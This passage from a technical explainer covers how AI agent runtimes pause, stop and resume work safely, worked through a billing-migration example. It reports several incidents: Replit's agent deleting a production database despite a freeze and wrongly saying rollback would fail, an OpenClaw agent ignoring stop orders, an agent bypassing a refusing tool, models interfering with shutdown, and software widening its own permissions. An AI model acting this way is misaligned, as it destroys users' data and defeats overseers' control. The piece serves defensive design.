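- A record lists what the agent did, what it did not do, and which actions have an unknown outcome.

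In a planned stop, the runtime first completes or undoes the current work, then releases locks, writes the final record and deactivates the credentials. In an emergency, the credentials are deactivated first and someone else has to complete the remaining steps. The runtime should also record each action before sending it and add the result afterwards. If it recorded only the result, a crash after the action was sent but before the result was written would leave no trace of the action.

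Blocking new actions alone does not meet these conditions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a "fail-closed" design, in which an action goes ahead only if every applicable control explicitly allows it. This would keep a faulty agent from closing the wrong account, but it would also keep a healthy one from closing an old account whose replacement is already live. The paper's six possible interventions include pause and *rollback*, which reverses a change that has already taken effect.

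For a related reason, IEC 61508 does not use the concept of "fail safe". According to the 1997 draft, the concept may be useful where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but the standard has to cover far more complex systems. A spring-loaded valve fits those conditions much better than an agent that chooses its own steps.

### Stopping halfway through account 6,214

Suppose the operator orders a halt at 3 a.m., just after the agent has copied account 6,214 into the new billing system. The old account is still open, so both systems will charge the customer at 6 a.m. How long the agent can safely stay paused depends on the last step it completed.

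| Last completed step | Customer's position | How long this can last |
|---|---|---|
| Read the old record | Nothing has changed | Indefinitely |
| Created the new account | Two live accounts | Until 6 a.m., when both systems charge the customer |
| Closed the old account | One live account, but no notice of the move | Perhaps a few days |
| Sent the e-mail | Fully moved | Indefinitely |

*Stopping at once* is the quickest option and requires nothing more from the agent. But it leaves the customer with two live accounts, which someone has three hours to fix. If the agent creates accounts in batches of 500 before closing the old ones, 500 customers could pay twice.

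*Finishing the account* takes about three seconds at the planned pace. It requires a working credential, a reachable old system and an agent that the operator still trusts. The agent does not need to send the e-mail before it stops, because closing the old account removes the risk of a double charge. The record can list the e-mail as still to be sent.

*Undoing the account* means deleting the new copy, which leaves the customer where they started. This is the best choice if the operator ordered the halt because the agent was copying balances incorrectly. Finishing would leave the customer with only the wrong balance. But the runtime must first check that nobody has used the new account. If the customer has made a payment through it, deleting it could lose the record of that payment.

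For an ordinary pause, it is usually best to let the agent finish the account. In a suspected hijack, the operator should stop the agent at once and have someone else finish or undo the account before six. In either case, if it is unclear whether the create request succeeded, someone has to find out first.

A better design would avoid most of this choice. The agent could create the new account with billing switched off, close the old account, and only then switch billing on. Wherever it stopped, at most one system would charge the customer. At worst, neither system would bill the customer that morning, and the company could send a late invoice.

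### Repeating a call safely

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to €40 is idempotent, but adding €40 to it is not. If the reply to an idempotent call gets lost, the runtime can send the call again.

Creating an account is not naturally idempotent, since a second request may create a second account. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to the request. The new billing system stores the key with the request's result. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of creating another account.

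The runtime, not the model, should generate this key and save it before sending the request. A model that retries after an error may write a slightly different request with a new key, which the billing system would treat as a new order. The runtime must also account for how long keys are stored. If the billing system discards them after a day, a run that resumes after a long weekend is no longer protected against duplicate orders.

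Repeating even an idempotent call can do damage if the data has changed since the first attempt. Suppose the agent sets a customer's address, the reply gets lost, and the customer then updates the address. If the agent repeats its call, it restores the old address. The runtime can prevent this by sending the record's version number with the call, so that the database refuses the change if the record is no longer at that version. Duplicate e-mails are harder to prevent, because an ordinary mail server may deliver a message twice if it receives it twice.

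### Undoing completed steps

A single database can cancel an open transaction and restore the earlier data. The billing migration involves two billing systems and a mail server, which usually can't share one transaction. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to handle long jobs of this kind in 1987, which they called a *saga*. They divided the job into smaller transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and gave every one except the last a *compensating action*, *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ₋₁, which undoes its effect. The system then guarantees one of two results. Either all the steps run, or the first *j* steps run and their compensating actions follow in reverse order:

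*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

In the billing migration, *T*₁ creates the new account, *T*₂ closes the old one and *T*₃ sends the e-mail. *C*₁ deletes the new account and *C*₂ reopens the old one. If the runtime has to undo the run after *T*₂, it reopens the old account before deleting the new one, so the customer always has an account. The irreversible e-mail comes last because the last step needs no compensating action.

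A compensating action does not restore the earlier state exactly. A refund cancels a payment, but both appear on the customer's statement. Other programs can read the intermediate state, so a revenue report that runs between *T*₁ and *C*₁ may count the customer twice. A compensating action can also fail halfway, so it should be idempotent too.

Sagas are harder to use with agents because nobody knows an agent's steps in advance. Developers can't write the compensating actions for a particular run ahead of time, so each tool has to come with its own. The provider of a "create account" tool could supply a matching "delete account" call, and the runtime could store that call with the new account's number. Some actions can be undone only with preparation; for example, the runtime can restore a deleted row only if it saved a copy first. If a tool has no compensating action, the operator should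 know that before the agent uses it.

### The EU AI Act's "safe state"

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14(4)(e), in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

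This requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Machinery will have its own requirements. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only moves billing accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

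Article 14 does not define "safe state". Engineers can turn to standards such as IEC 60204-1 for factory machines, but the article provides no equivalent for software agents. It sets no time limit for the halt and does not specify whether the system must complete or undo unfinished work, whether its credentials must stop working, or who may restart it.

Suppose an agent that screens job applicants has sent 300 rejections out of 800 when someone notices that it is misreading foreign degrees and presses "stop". The agent now has no call in progress, no lock and no working credential, so it has technically halted safely. But up to 300 people may have been wrongly rejected. Article 14(4)(d) separately requires that people be able to override or reverse the system's output, but it does not specify how this applies to an e-mail that applicants have already read.

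The company that sells the agent may not be able to settle these points alone, because it may not know which tools its customers will connect. Article 14 lets it build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. In practice, the customer may have to define a safe state for each tool. Technical standards could provide a common definition, but the EU cited delays in producing them as one reason for postponing the rules.

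## Pausing a run and making the pause hold

An operator pauses a run to keep its work while someone investigates a problem. The colleague who halted the billing migration wanted to check a complaint and then let the run continue. The pause has to last until someone resumes the run, even if the model issues another tool call, a retry timer goes off or the runtime restarts.

### Paused, draining, waiting and cancelled

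| State | Does work continue? | What ends it | Can the same run continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining | Only work already begun | The current work finishes | Yes, if a pause follows |
| Paused | No | Someone lifts the order, or the rule behind it no longer applies | Yes |
| Waiting for an answer | Not on the matter in question | The answer arrives | Yes |
| Cancelled | No | Nothing | No, someone must start a new run |

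A run can be paused and waiting for an answer at the same time. Suppose the operator pauses the migration while the write-off proposal is still open, and the finance manager then approves the proposal. The runtime should store the approval but leave the run paused, because the manager approved only the write-off and did not lift the operator's pause. A runtime that used a single "waiting" flag for both would resume the migration.

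Tallam's five-plane architecture for governing agents formally defines Pause with three inputs: the run's execution state σ, a condition φ that ends the pause, and an optional time limit τ. The runtime keeps σ and issues a resumption token. When φ becomes true or τ elapses, the run continues from σ, and later policy checks have access to the evidence for φ.

For the migration, σ might be the position after account 6,213, and φ might be "the complaint is closed". If the time limit τ were four hours, a pause that began at 2 a.m. would end at 6 a.m. whether or not anyone had looked at the complaint. Tallam's Defer operation also waits for a condition, but its deadline is safer because when it passes, the policy engine makes a new decision, often to pause the run or refer the matter to a higher authority.

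Tallam treats an outright refusal as a pause that never ends. A dashboard should still show refusals and pauses differently, since nobody expects to resume a refused action.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had declared a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The agent still deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr reported that the deletion removed 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent had been given eleven warnings in capital letters.

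None of those warnings changed what the agent could do. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce, and that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this should "never be possible".

The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data himself. The agent's claim that it panicked deserves no more trust than its claim about the rollback, since a model can produce a plausible reason for an action without any record of what caused it.

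Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases. Masad announced in a 20 July post, reproduced by NDTV, that the rollout had begun. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes the app, but only if the user approves them first. This separation would have prevented the July deletion. But it is a permanent limit on database access rather than a pause, so an agent told to freeze could still rewrite the app's code.

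Masad also promised a mode for planning without risk to the code, and Replit's changelog for September 5, 2025 announced it as Plan mode. SaaStr doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's documentation now describes planning in two ways. The page on Plan mode describes a switch beside the chat box and an approval step before building starts. The page on when to plan and when to build describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to say if they want only a plan, which means relying on an instruction again.

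### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

OpenClaw is an agent program that runs on a user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her e-mail. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the runtime shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can read at once. By Yue's account, compaction removed her instruction to wait. She then sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., first asking what the agent was doing and then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing delete commands until she ran to the computer and killed all the processes on it, according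 to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Compaction explains the lost instruction, but not why three direct orders failed during the deletions. The screenshots do not show whether the runtime held the orders back or the model received them and kept deleting. Yue had not found the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

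Within days of Yue's post, OpenClaw's developers released version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the runtime's existing list of stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, contains all three of her orders to stop. When a message matches a phrase on the list, the runtime aborts the run without involving the model.

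A message triggers a stop only if all of it matches a stop phrase, apart from capitals and final punctuation. In what appears to be a copy of OpenClaw's test file on Hugging Face, "do not do that" triggers a stop and "please do not do that" does not. By default, the runtime passes any other message to the model at the next break between model calls, and the model decides how to respond. Users can also choose a setting that holds messages until the current run has ended, which is too late for a request to stop. People who know the /stop command don't have to guess which phrases work. The stop phrases and /stop all cancel the run, so they can't be used to pause it and continue later.

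### Five places to impose a pause

Lemkin and Yue both gave their orders in the conversation, which is the weakest of the places where a pause can act.

| Where the pause acts | How soon it acts | What it may leave unfinished | Does it depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the conversation | At the next model call, if the model complies | Anything | Entirely |
| Flag that the runtime checks between steps | When the current step ends | A customer between two steps | No |
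| Gateway that refuses tool calls | At the next tool call | A customer between two calls, with the model still running | No, if every call passes through it |
| Revoked credentials | When each service next checks the credential | A customer whom the agent can no longer finish moving | No |
| Suspended process | Almost at once, on that computer | Open connections, locks and half-read replies | No |

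**Instruction.** *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes AFS, a platform for agents that carry out long scientific projects. Based on the team's own runs, it ranks a rule in the prompt as the weakest kind of control, because a model under pressure restates the rule and then works around it. In tests published in 2025, some models also interfered with attempts to shut them down. An instruction is still worth sending alongside a stronger control, because it lets a cooperative model stop its work in an orderly way.

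**Runtime flag.** The runtime checks a stored value before each step and stops if it is "paused". If it checks after every tool call, the migration may halt with one customer live in both billing systems. If it checks only after each account, the run finishes the current account and halts cleanly, but a slow call can delay the halt for a long time.

AFS therefore acts on a stop order as soon as it arrives, whereas an ordinary message waits until the run reaches a safe point. To stop the run, the runtime cuts off the text the model is generating, sets a flag on the run and on every sub-agent, and interrupts tools running on the same machine. Stopping immediately suits an emergency better than a planned pause.

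The runtime must also keep the flag in permanent storage and read it at startup. If the flag exists only in memory, a crash erases the pause.

**Gateway.** A gateway is a separate program that all tool calls pass through. It can block a whole group of agents at once, even if one agent's runtime is faulty. But the model keeps running and may look for a way around the refusals. One AFS agent tried to mark a manuscript as final, and the tool responsible for this refused because a review was still open. The agent then saved the manuscript through a different tool, writing in the "final" mark itself. IdeaHorizon Team then made the second tool reject such marks. A migration agent that can run its own scripts might likewise call the billing system directly, so a gateway can enforce a pause only if the agent has no other network path or credential. The runtime should also stop calling the model,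 or the company will pay for hours of refused requests.

**Credentials.** Revoking a credential also stops an agent that has found a way around the gateway. How fast this works depends on the service. Some services check each request with the credential's issuer, while others accept a signed token until it expires, so a ten-minute token may keep working for up to ten minutes after revocation. Each service the agent uses may need a separate revocation. After revocation, the run needs new authority to continue, which turns an ordinary pause into a wait for reauthorization.

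An operating system can freeze a process between two instructions and keep its memory intact. While frozen, the process cannot release a database lock, answer a status request or detect that a service has closed its connection. When resumed, it continues as if no time had passed and may use an account balance it read six hours earlier.

Killing the process, as Yue did, loses whatever the runtime had not saved, and may stop the task only temporarily. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but someone who killed the program to stop a deletion could see the deletion start again. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* specifies that sub-agents interrupted by a restart can resume, while an explicit stop is final. The runtime can distinguish the two only if it receives and records the user's stop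 order before it shuts down.

For a planned pause of the migration, the operator should set the runtime flag first, and the gateway should refuse further calls if the run has not halted within, say, a minute. If the operator suspects a hijack, they should start with the gateway and the credentials instead.

### Seven points in the agent's loop

A runtime also has to decide when in its loop to halt. Tallam identifies seven points at which a governance system can observe an agent and intervene. The table applies them to the creation of a new billing account.

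| Point | In the migration | Effect of a pause here |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | The agent plans to move account 6,214 | No change to the customer |
| Context retrieval | It reads the old record | No change, but the data may go out of date |
| Tool selection | It chooses "create account" | No change |
| Argument generation | It fills in the name and balance | No change |
| Action commit | The request is about to leave for the new system | Last chance to stop without having to undo anything |
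| Output return | The reply arrives with an account number | The customer has two live accounts |
| Audit emission | The runtime seals the record of the action | The account exists, but its record is incomplete |

Many existing systems check only at action commit, because that is where the agent calls a tool. Tallam considers plan formation a more powerful place to check, since a policy engine can evaluate the whole plan before any part takes effect, but most runtimes offer little access to that point. Plan formation is also the cleanest place to halt for an ordinary pause of the migration, provided the agent plans one account at a time.

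In runtimes that separate planning from execution, a run is easy to pause at plan formation, tool selection, argument generation and output return. Pausing at context retrieval or action commit may require coordination with the systems that control data and network traffic. To pause at action commit, the runtime must keep the contents of the call, its idempotency token and a checkpoint from just before the call.

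Tallam defines all six kinds of intervention, including Pause, as available at all seven points, but the paper's list of the state to preserve does not provide for a pause at audit emission. Leaving it out seems right, because the action has already happened by then and a pause would only delay the evidence of it. Tallam tested the policy engine, which reaches a decision in a few millionths of a second, but has not yet tested the full architecture with a working agent.

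### Calls, retries, schedules and sub-agents

A pause that stops the model and blocks new calls can still leave other parts of the run active.

*Calls already sent* continue on the system that received them. If the new billing system has received a request to create an account, it will probably do so even while the agent is paused. The runtime should accept and store the reply during the pause, but not act on it. The forty-minute export runs on the tool's server and will finish unless someone cancels it there.

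When AFS submits a long computing job to an outside machine, it records the job under a unique number both before and after submission. If it cannot store the second record, it marks the job as submitted and not to be sent again. It later uses the number to query the outside scheduler about what happened to the job.

Queued retries can break a pause without any action by the model. Suppose the mail server rejects a message at 1:58, the runtime sets a timer to try again at 2:03, and the run is paused at 2:00. If the runtime checks for a pause only before model calls, the e-mail still goes out at 2:03. The runtime also has to check whenever a retry timer goes off. When the run resumes, it should spread out the overdue retries, or they will all reach the mail server at once.

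*Scheduled jobs* may continue when a run is paused. If the agent has asked the company's scheduler to send reminders at 5 a.m., the scheduler will still send them unless the runtime suspends the job. The runtime can do that only if it recorded which run created the job. If it does suspend the reminders, an operator who lifts the pause at 7 a.m. has to decide whether they are still worth sending.

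*Sub-agents* are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. Whether a stop order also stops them depends on how someone gives it. In OpenClaw, /stop cancels the session's work, clears its queues and cancels its active sub-agents. An order to stop one run also cancels that run's sub-agents but leaves unrelated work alone. If another program sends an abort command that names no run, the sub-agents keep running.

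Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background also survive a stop. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to ask the agent to kill such a command, so finishing the stop depends on the model. OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, with the number of sub-agents that stopped and the number that did not. A pause needs the same kind of report, because an operator who sees "paused" will assume that everything is paused.

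AFS also passes pauses upward. When a sub-agent pauses to ask a question, the agent that started it pauses too, and so on up to whoever is directing the work. That person answers the most deeply nested question first. If the runtime does not accept the answer, the sub-agent that asked stays paused.

Letting permissions expire is a slower way to reach every sub-agent. In Tallam's design, an agent can delegate only permissions it has, and they must expire no later than its own. If the operator stops renewing the migration agent's permissions, its sub-agents lose theirs no later than it does, even if no stop order reaches them.

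A remote agent at another company is harder to pause. A2A has no paused state, so a finance department that has delegated an export through it can only cancel the task or let it continue. To pause it, the two companies would have to agree on a method of their own.

### Saving the work before announcing the pause

A paused status implies that the runtime has kept the work. AFS saves the conversation and a checkpoint of the project's files before any wait without a fixed end, including a pause, and announces the pause only after saving. *Research-Native by Construction* explains that this order prevents a person's answer from referring to work that does not exist.

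Suppose the migration runtime announced the pause first and crashed before saving its progress on account 6,214. The operator would see "paused" and might tell a colleague that the new account was ready to check. But the saved record would end at account 6,213, so the agent might create account 6,214 again after a restart. If the runtime saves its progress first, a crash between the two steps leaves a complete record and an outdated "working" label, which is much easier to correct.

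The paper describes this rule as part of a design and does not test it against alternatives, but the argument for it is simple. The main drawback is minor, in that "paused" appears a little later. The dashboard can show "pausing" in the meantime, much as a PackML machine reports Holding before Held.

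## Resuming from a saved point

A runtime that saved its progress before a pause can load it hours later, but it may not continue from the exact line of code where it stopped. Many runtimes rerun the whole step that contains that line, so if the step had already sent a customer an e-mail, the customer gets another. Even a perfectly restored state can be the wrong one to continue from, because the world has changed since it was saved or the saved work was faulty.

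### LangGraph restarts the node

LangGraph is a library for building agents as a graph of *nodes*, each a piece of ordinary code. A component called a checkpointer saves the run's state under an identifier called the thread ID. LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, describes how a run stops for a person and continues:

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with a question, such as whether to write off €212.
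2. LangGraph halts the node, saves the state and passes the question to the application.
3. The run waits, with no time limit.
4. Someone answers, and the application calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the answer.
5. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the node continues past it.

Suppose one node in the billing migration handles disputed balances. It e-mails the customer that the balance is under review, requests the finance manager's approval for a write-off, and then records the write-off. At 1 a.m. the node sends the e-mail and pauses for the approval. By design, it restarts from its first line after each answer, so when the manager approves at nine, the customer receives a second e-mail about a review that has just ended. If the node needed two answers from the manager, one after the other, the customer would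 receive three e-mails.

LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. In a post on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Setu complains that splitting nodes this way "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". Developers can instead wrap a side effect, such as sending an e-mail, in a *task*. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, LangGraph stores the result of a completed task and reuses it when the run resumes.

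The amount of progress lost in a crash depends on when LangGraph saves. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run finishes, fails or reaches an interrupt, so a crash at 3 a.m. could lose the record of the whole night's work. In "async" mode, it saves while the next step runs, so there is a small risk of losing a checkpoint. In "sync" mode, it saves before the next step starts. The migration needs "sync" because losing the record of who has been moved would be much worse than a slightly slower run.

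LangGraph 1.2 and later can drain a run for a planned stop, finishing the nodes in progress before saving a checkpoint. Draining does not cut retries short, so if a node keeps trying to reach a mail server that is down, the run stops only after the retries succeed or run out.

### The OpenAI Agents SDK saves the pending call

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a software kit for building agents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that when the model requests a tool that needs approval, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool. The SDK returns the interruption with a resumable state. The application approves or rejects the call and passes the state back to continue the same run. If the decision may take a while, the application can convert the state to text, store it and load it later.

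The run halts before the tool starts, so approving the call does not repeat any of the tool's work. But the saved state can still list an action as pending after the tool has completed it. Suppose the application loads the state, the manager approves the write-off and the tool records it, but the program crashes before saving the new state. The database still lists the write-off as pending, so the next program to load the state may write off the sum again. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, notes that a double-click or a retry after a timeout can also replay an approval. He recommends tying each side effect to the tool call's identifier and refusing to run it twice.

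According to OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of the SDK's page on approvals, the saved state also includes any decision to approve all later calls to a tool for the rest of the run. If the manager approved write-offs this way at 10 p.m., the approval still applies when a colleague resumes the run the next morning.

OpenAI also advises developers to store a version marker with the state, because the model, prompt or tools may change during a long wait. If the write-off tool switched from euros to cents during that wait, an approved write-off of €212 would become €2.12.

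### Temporal replays the history

Temporal is a *durable workflow engine*, software that lets long jobs continue after a crash. It separates the *workflow*, the code that determines what happens next, from *activities*, which interact with outside systems. In Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the agent's loop runs in the workflow and each model call is an activity. A person's approval reaches the workflow as a message called a *signal*, as Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows.

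Temporal records the run's progress in an event history. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* follows a run whose worker, the process that executes the code, crashes partway through:

1. After a timeout, ten seconds by default, Temporal schedules the work again.
2. A worker fetches the history and runs the workflow code from the beginning with the original input.
3. When the code asks for an activity that the history lists as completed, the worker uses the stored result and does not run the activity.
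4. Once the code passes the last recorded event, activities run for real again.

Replay works only if the code makes the same requests in the same order each time. In Temporal's example, a workflow draws a random number to decide whether to wait. It draws 84 on the first run and 14 on the replay, so the replay takes a different path and cannot continue. A language model may also propose a different action when given the same record, so the model call has to be an activity. The replay then reads the model's recorded answer instead of calling the model again.

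A worker can still crash after completing an activity but before reporting it. If this happens after the mail server has accepted a message, Temporal runs the activity again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* says that the workflow will *observe* a retried activity as completed exactly once, although it may have run several times. An operator could therefore see one completed e-mail activity in the history when the customer has received two e-mails.

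### Side effects that happen twice

Engineers call a system *exactly-once* if each effect happens one time, and *at-least-once* if an effect may happen more than once. *Durable workflows*, from the documentation for LlamaIndex, another agent framework, describes resumption as at-least-once. Completed steps do not run again, but an interrupted step restarts from the beginning.

| Runtime | Where the run continues | What can repeat a side effect |
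|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Start of the node | Code before an interrupt, or a crash during the node |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The pending tool call | Loading the same saved state twice |
| Temporal | Start of the workflow, using stored results | A crash between an activity and its report |
| LlamaIndex | Start of the interrupted step | Anything the step had already done |

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks with fixed sequences of commands and no language model, and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph 1.2.9 reused stored work after an interrupt but repeated some of it after Khan killed the process. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. A developer who moves the migration from one framework to another may therefore introduce duplicate e-mails without seeing any error. LangGraph and CrewAI change quickly, so later releases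 may behave differently.

Khan also had several processes resume the same waiting LangGraph run at once, as might happen if two colleagues both pressed "resume". In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, so ten processes would have made ten payments. Khan built an optional gate that prevents this by letting one process claim the approval in a shared database and refusing the others before any node runs.

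An agent that is unsure whether a call succeeded can look for its effect and repeat the call only if it finds nothing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) shows that such checks cannot guarantee exactly-once behaviour when a change may take effect late. If the new billing system needs a minute to create an account and the agent looks after thirty seconds, the agent finds nothing and requests a second account. Idempotency keys solve the problem if the service executes at most one request per key. Under the paper's definition, a duplicate still counts as a duplicate even if someone later reverses it.

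Temporal's *Error handling* recommends making the key by combining the identifiers of the run and the activity. That key stays the same when Temporal retries an activity, but changes if an operator cancels the migration and starts a new run. A key made from the customer number and the step, such as "6214-create", would prevent duplicates in both cases, but it would also block a deliberate second attempt after someone had undone the first.

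### When an accurate checkpoint is the wrong place to continue

Suppose the operator pauses the migration at 3 a.m., after account 6,214, and wants to resume it at 9 a.m. Even if the checkpoint is accurate in every detail, it may not be suitable to resume from.

Outside data may have changed while the agent was paused. If the agent copies balances from an export made at midnight, it will miss the charges the old system made at 6 a.m., and a customer who owes €40 may appear to owe nothing. LangChain recommends re-reading outside data such as prices or stock levels after a long interrupt, before changing anything.

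An approval may no longer be valid when a saved run resumes. For example, a manager's permission for a write-off may have expired at midnight, or the manager may have changed jobs. Holloran recommends checking permissions again when the action runs, since roles can change while a saved run is queued.

The saved work may also fail a check during the pause. For example, an accountant might find that the agent has copied balances incorrectly since account 6,001. The newest checkpoint would then contain 214 faulty accounts.

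Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, propose a way to handle all three. Let *B*ₜ be the set of saved states available at time *t*. They distinguish the newest saved state, *s*ₜ, from the newest state supported for reuse, *ℓ*ₜ:

*s*ₜ = max *B*ₜ

*ℓ*ₜ = max {*b* ∈ *B*ₜ : Supported(*b*)}

Here "max" means the most recent, and Supported(*b*) is true if the current evidence and rules allow the run to continue from *b* after this failure. In the migration, *s*ₜ is the checkpoint after account 6,214 and *ℓ*ₜ is the one after account 6,000. A checkpoint can lose support without changing, for example when an approval expires.

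To resume, an agent needs both a supported state and an allowed next action. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds the runtime's record but leaves the new billing system unchanged. If the runtime restored the checkpoint saved after account 6,000 and carried on, the agent would create accounts 6,001 to 6,214 a second time. It might be allowed to correct those 214 accounts from the same checkpoint instead.

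Zhang and Liu therefore judge each saved state paired with a recovery action, such as retrying or replanning. The system either *grants* one permitted pair or *withholds* automatic continuation and then halts or refers the matter to someone. It may choose an older state over the newest supported one if the rules permit both.

They set four requirements for such a system:

1. It distinguishes states it has saved from states it may reuse.
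2. It decides whether to continue, from where and by what action, and gives the reason.
3. It carries out that decision, checks that any restored state matches the saved one, and stops when it has withheld permission.
4. It keeps the evidence for the decision and limits repeated recovery attempts.

For the migration, the fourth requirement means the list of completed actions must be stored outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, restoring the checkpoint at account 6,000 would erase the record of the 214 later accounts. Zhang and Liu also require tests in which stopping is wrong, because otherwise a system that always stopped would pass.

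### What the recoverability experiments tested

Zhang and Liu compared two rules for choosing where to resume. One always restored the newest checkpoint, and the other restored the newest checkpoint that had been eligible for reuse when the system saved it.

In four deterministic challenges, the system saved an eligible version A, then a newer but ineligible version B, and then hit a failure. The two tasks were editing a document and transforming a table. In each task, B was ineligible either because it failed validation or because a policy excluded it despite its valid structure.

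The 20 paired challenges used real files and a language model. The model rewrote an approved document with instructions to leave out a protected detail, such as a citation or heading. The researchers kept only rewrites that failed the check. A formatting tool then wrote to the file and timed out, so its status was unclear. Each rule restored its chosen version, and the model repaired the result.

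| Challenge | Rule | Chose the permitted version | Restored it exactly | Final result passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 deterministic | Newest saved | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 deterministic | Newest eligible | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 20 with files | Newest saved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 20 with files | Newest eligible | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The difference in choices follows from the design, since a rule that takes the newest version will take B whenever B is newest. The more useful result is that the final products all passed, so judging the recoveries by their outcome would have missed 24 forbidden starting points. The later repair made up for the mistake in the documents, but in the migration it might come after customers had already paid the wrong amounts.

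A separate test with 18 scenarios measured repeated work. In the longest tasks, restarting from the beginning required eight extra actions, while restoring a checkpoint required one. Both checkpoint rules chose the same checkpoint and so did equally well, which means the saving came from having checkpoints rather than from the rule used to choose them.

The authorization tests checked whether a decision to withhold authorization stops the system from continuing. They used six groups of three cases with the same starting data. In one case of each group, the evidence was current and the system had to continue. In another, all the evidence had expired. In the third, the checkpoint was usable, but an outside action with an unknown outcome ruled out every way of continuing. The system decided correctly in all 36 runs, granting authorization in 12 and withholding it in 24. A separate process controlled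 the state and issued single-use permissions, and it blocked all 84 attempts to get around it.

Zhang and Liu then replaced the program that requested actions with one that widened its own permissions, and the forbidden change went through. A checker that took its copy of the rules from the new program accepted the run as correct. The checker rejected the run when the trusted caller had kept its own copy of the rules from before the new program started, but it did not prevent or reverse the change. A company should therefore keep the rules for resuming an agent somewhere the agent's own software cannot rewrite them, and rely on the later check only to detect violations.

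These experiments can't show that a system will recognize a bad checkpoint by itself, because the researchers supplied the rules and the validators. They also chose the documents because they were faulty, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in practice. The file and authorization tests used separate software, and nobody has tested the whole design together. Zhang and Liu acknowledge that some existing workflow engines may already meet their requirements, but they didn't compare their design with those engines.

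### StateWise and outdated records

A checkpoint also carries many small facts the agent noted while working, such as which server to use or which customers have paid. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such records go out of date. They sampled 100 sessions of people working with coding agents and found 40 probable cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it. A model did the initial labelling, so the count is approximate.

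In their main example, an agent has a record that a branch of a software project is unprotected. The project has since protected it, but the agent still proposes to overwrite its history. StateWise steps in before the action runs:

1. It removes or changes one record at a time and asks the agent to plan again. If the proposed action changes, the agent was relying on that record.
2. It checks those records against the live system, or asks the developer about matters only the developer can settle.
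3. It saves any correction for later tasks, along with the old value and the evidence.
4. The agent plans again, and a separate check decides whether the new action may run.

In the example, the agent now submits its change for review instead of overwriting the branch. Peng and colleagues tested StateWise on 150 coding cases, 25 of which required the agent to stop.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
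|---|---|---|
| Key record correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Key record wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Key record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Key record wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the wrong record made the agent much safer but hardly more successful, because it then lacked information it needed. Clearing an agent's notes before it resumes is therefore a poor substitute for correcting them. StateWise also did better than the ordinary agent did when given correct records, so repairing the planted error can't account for all of its advantage.

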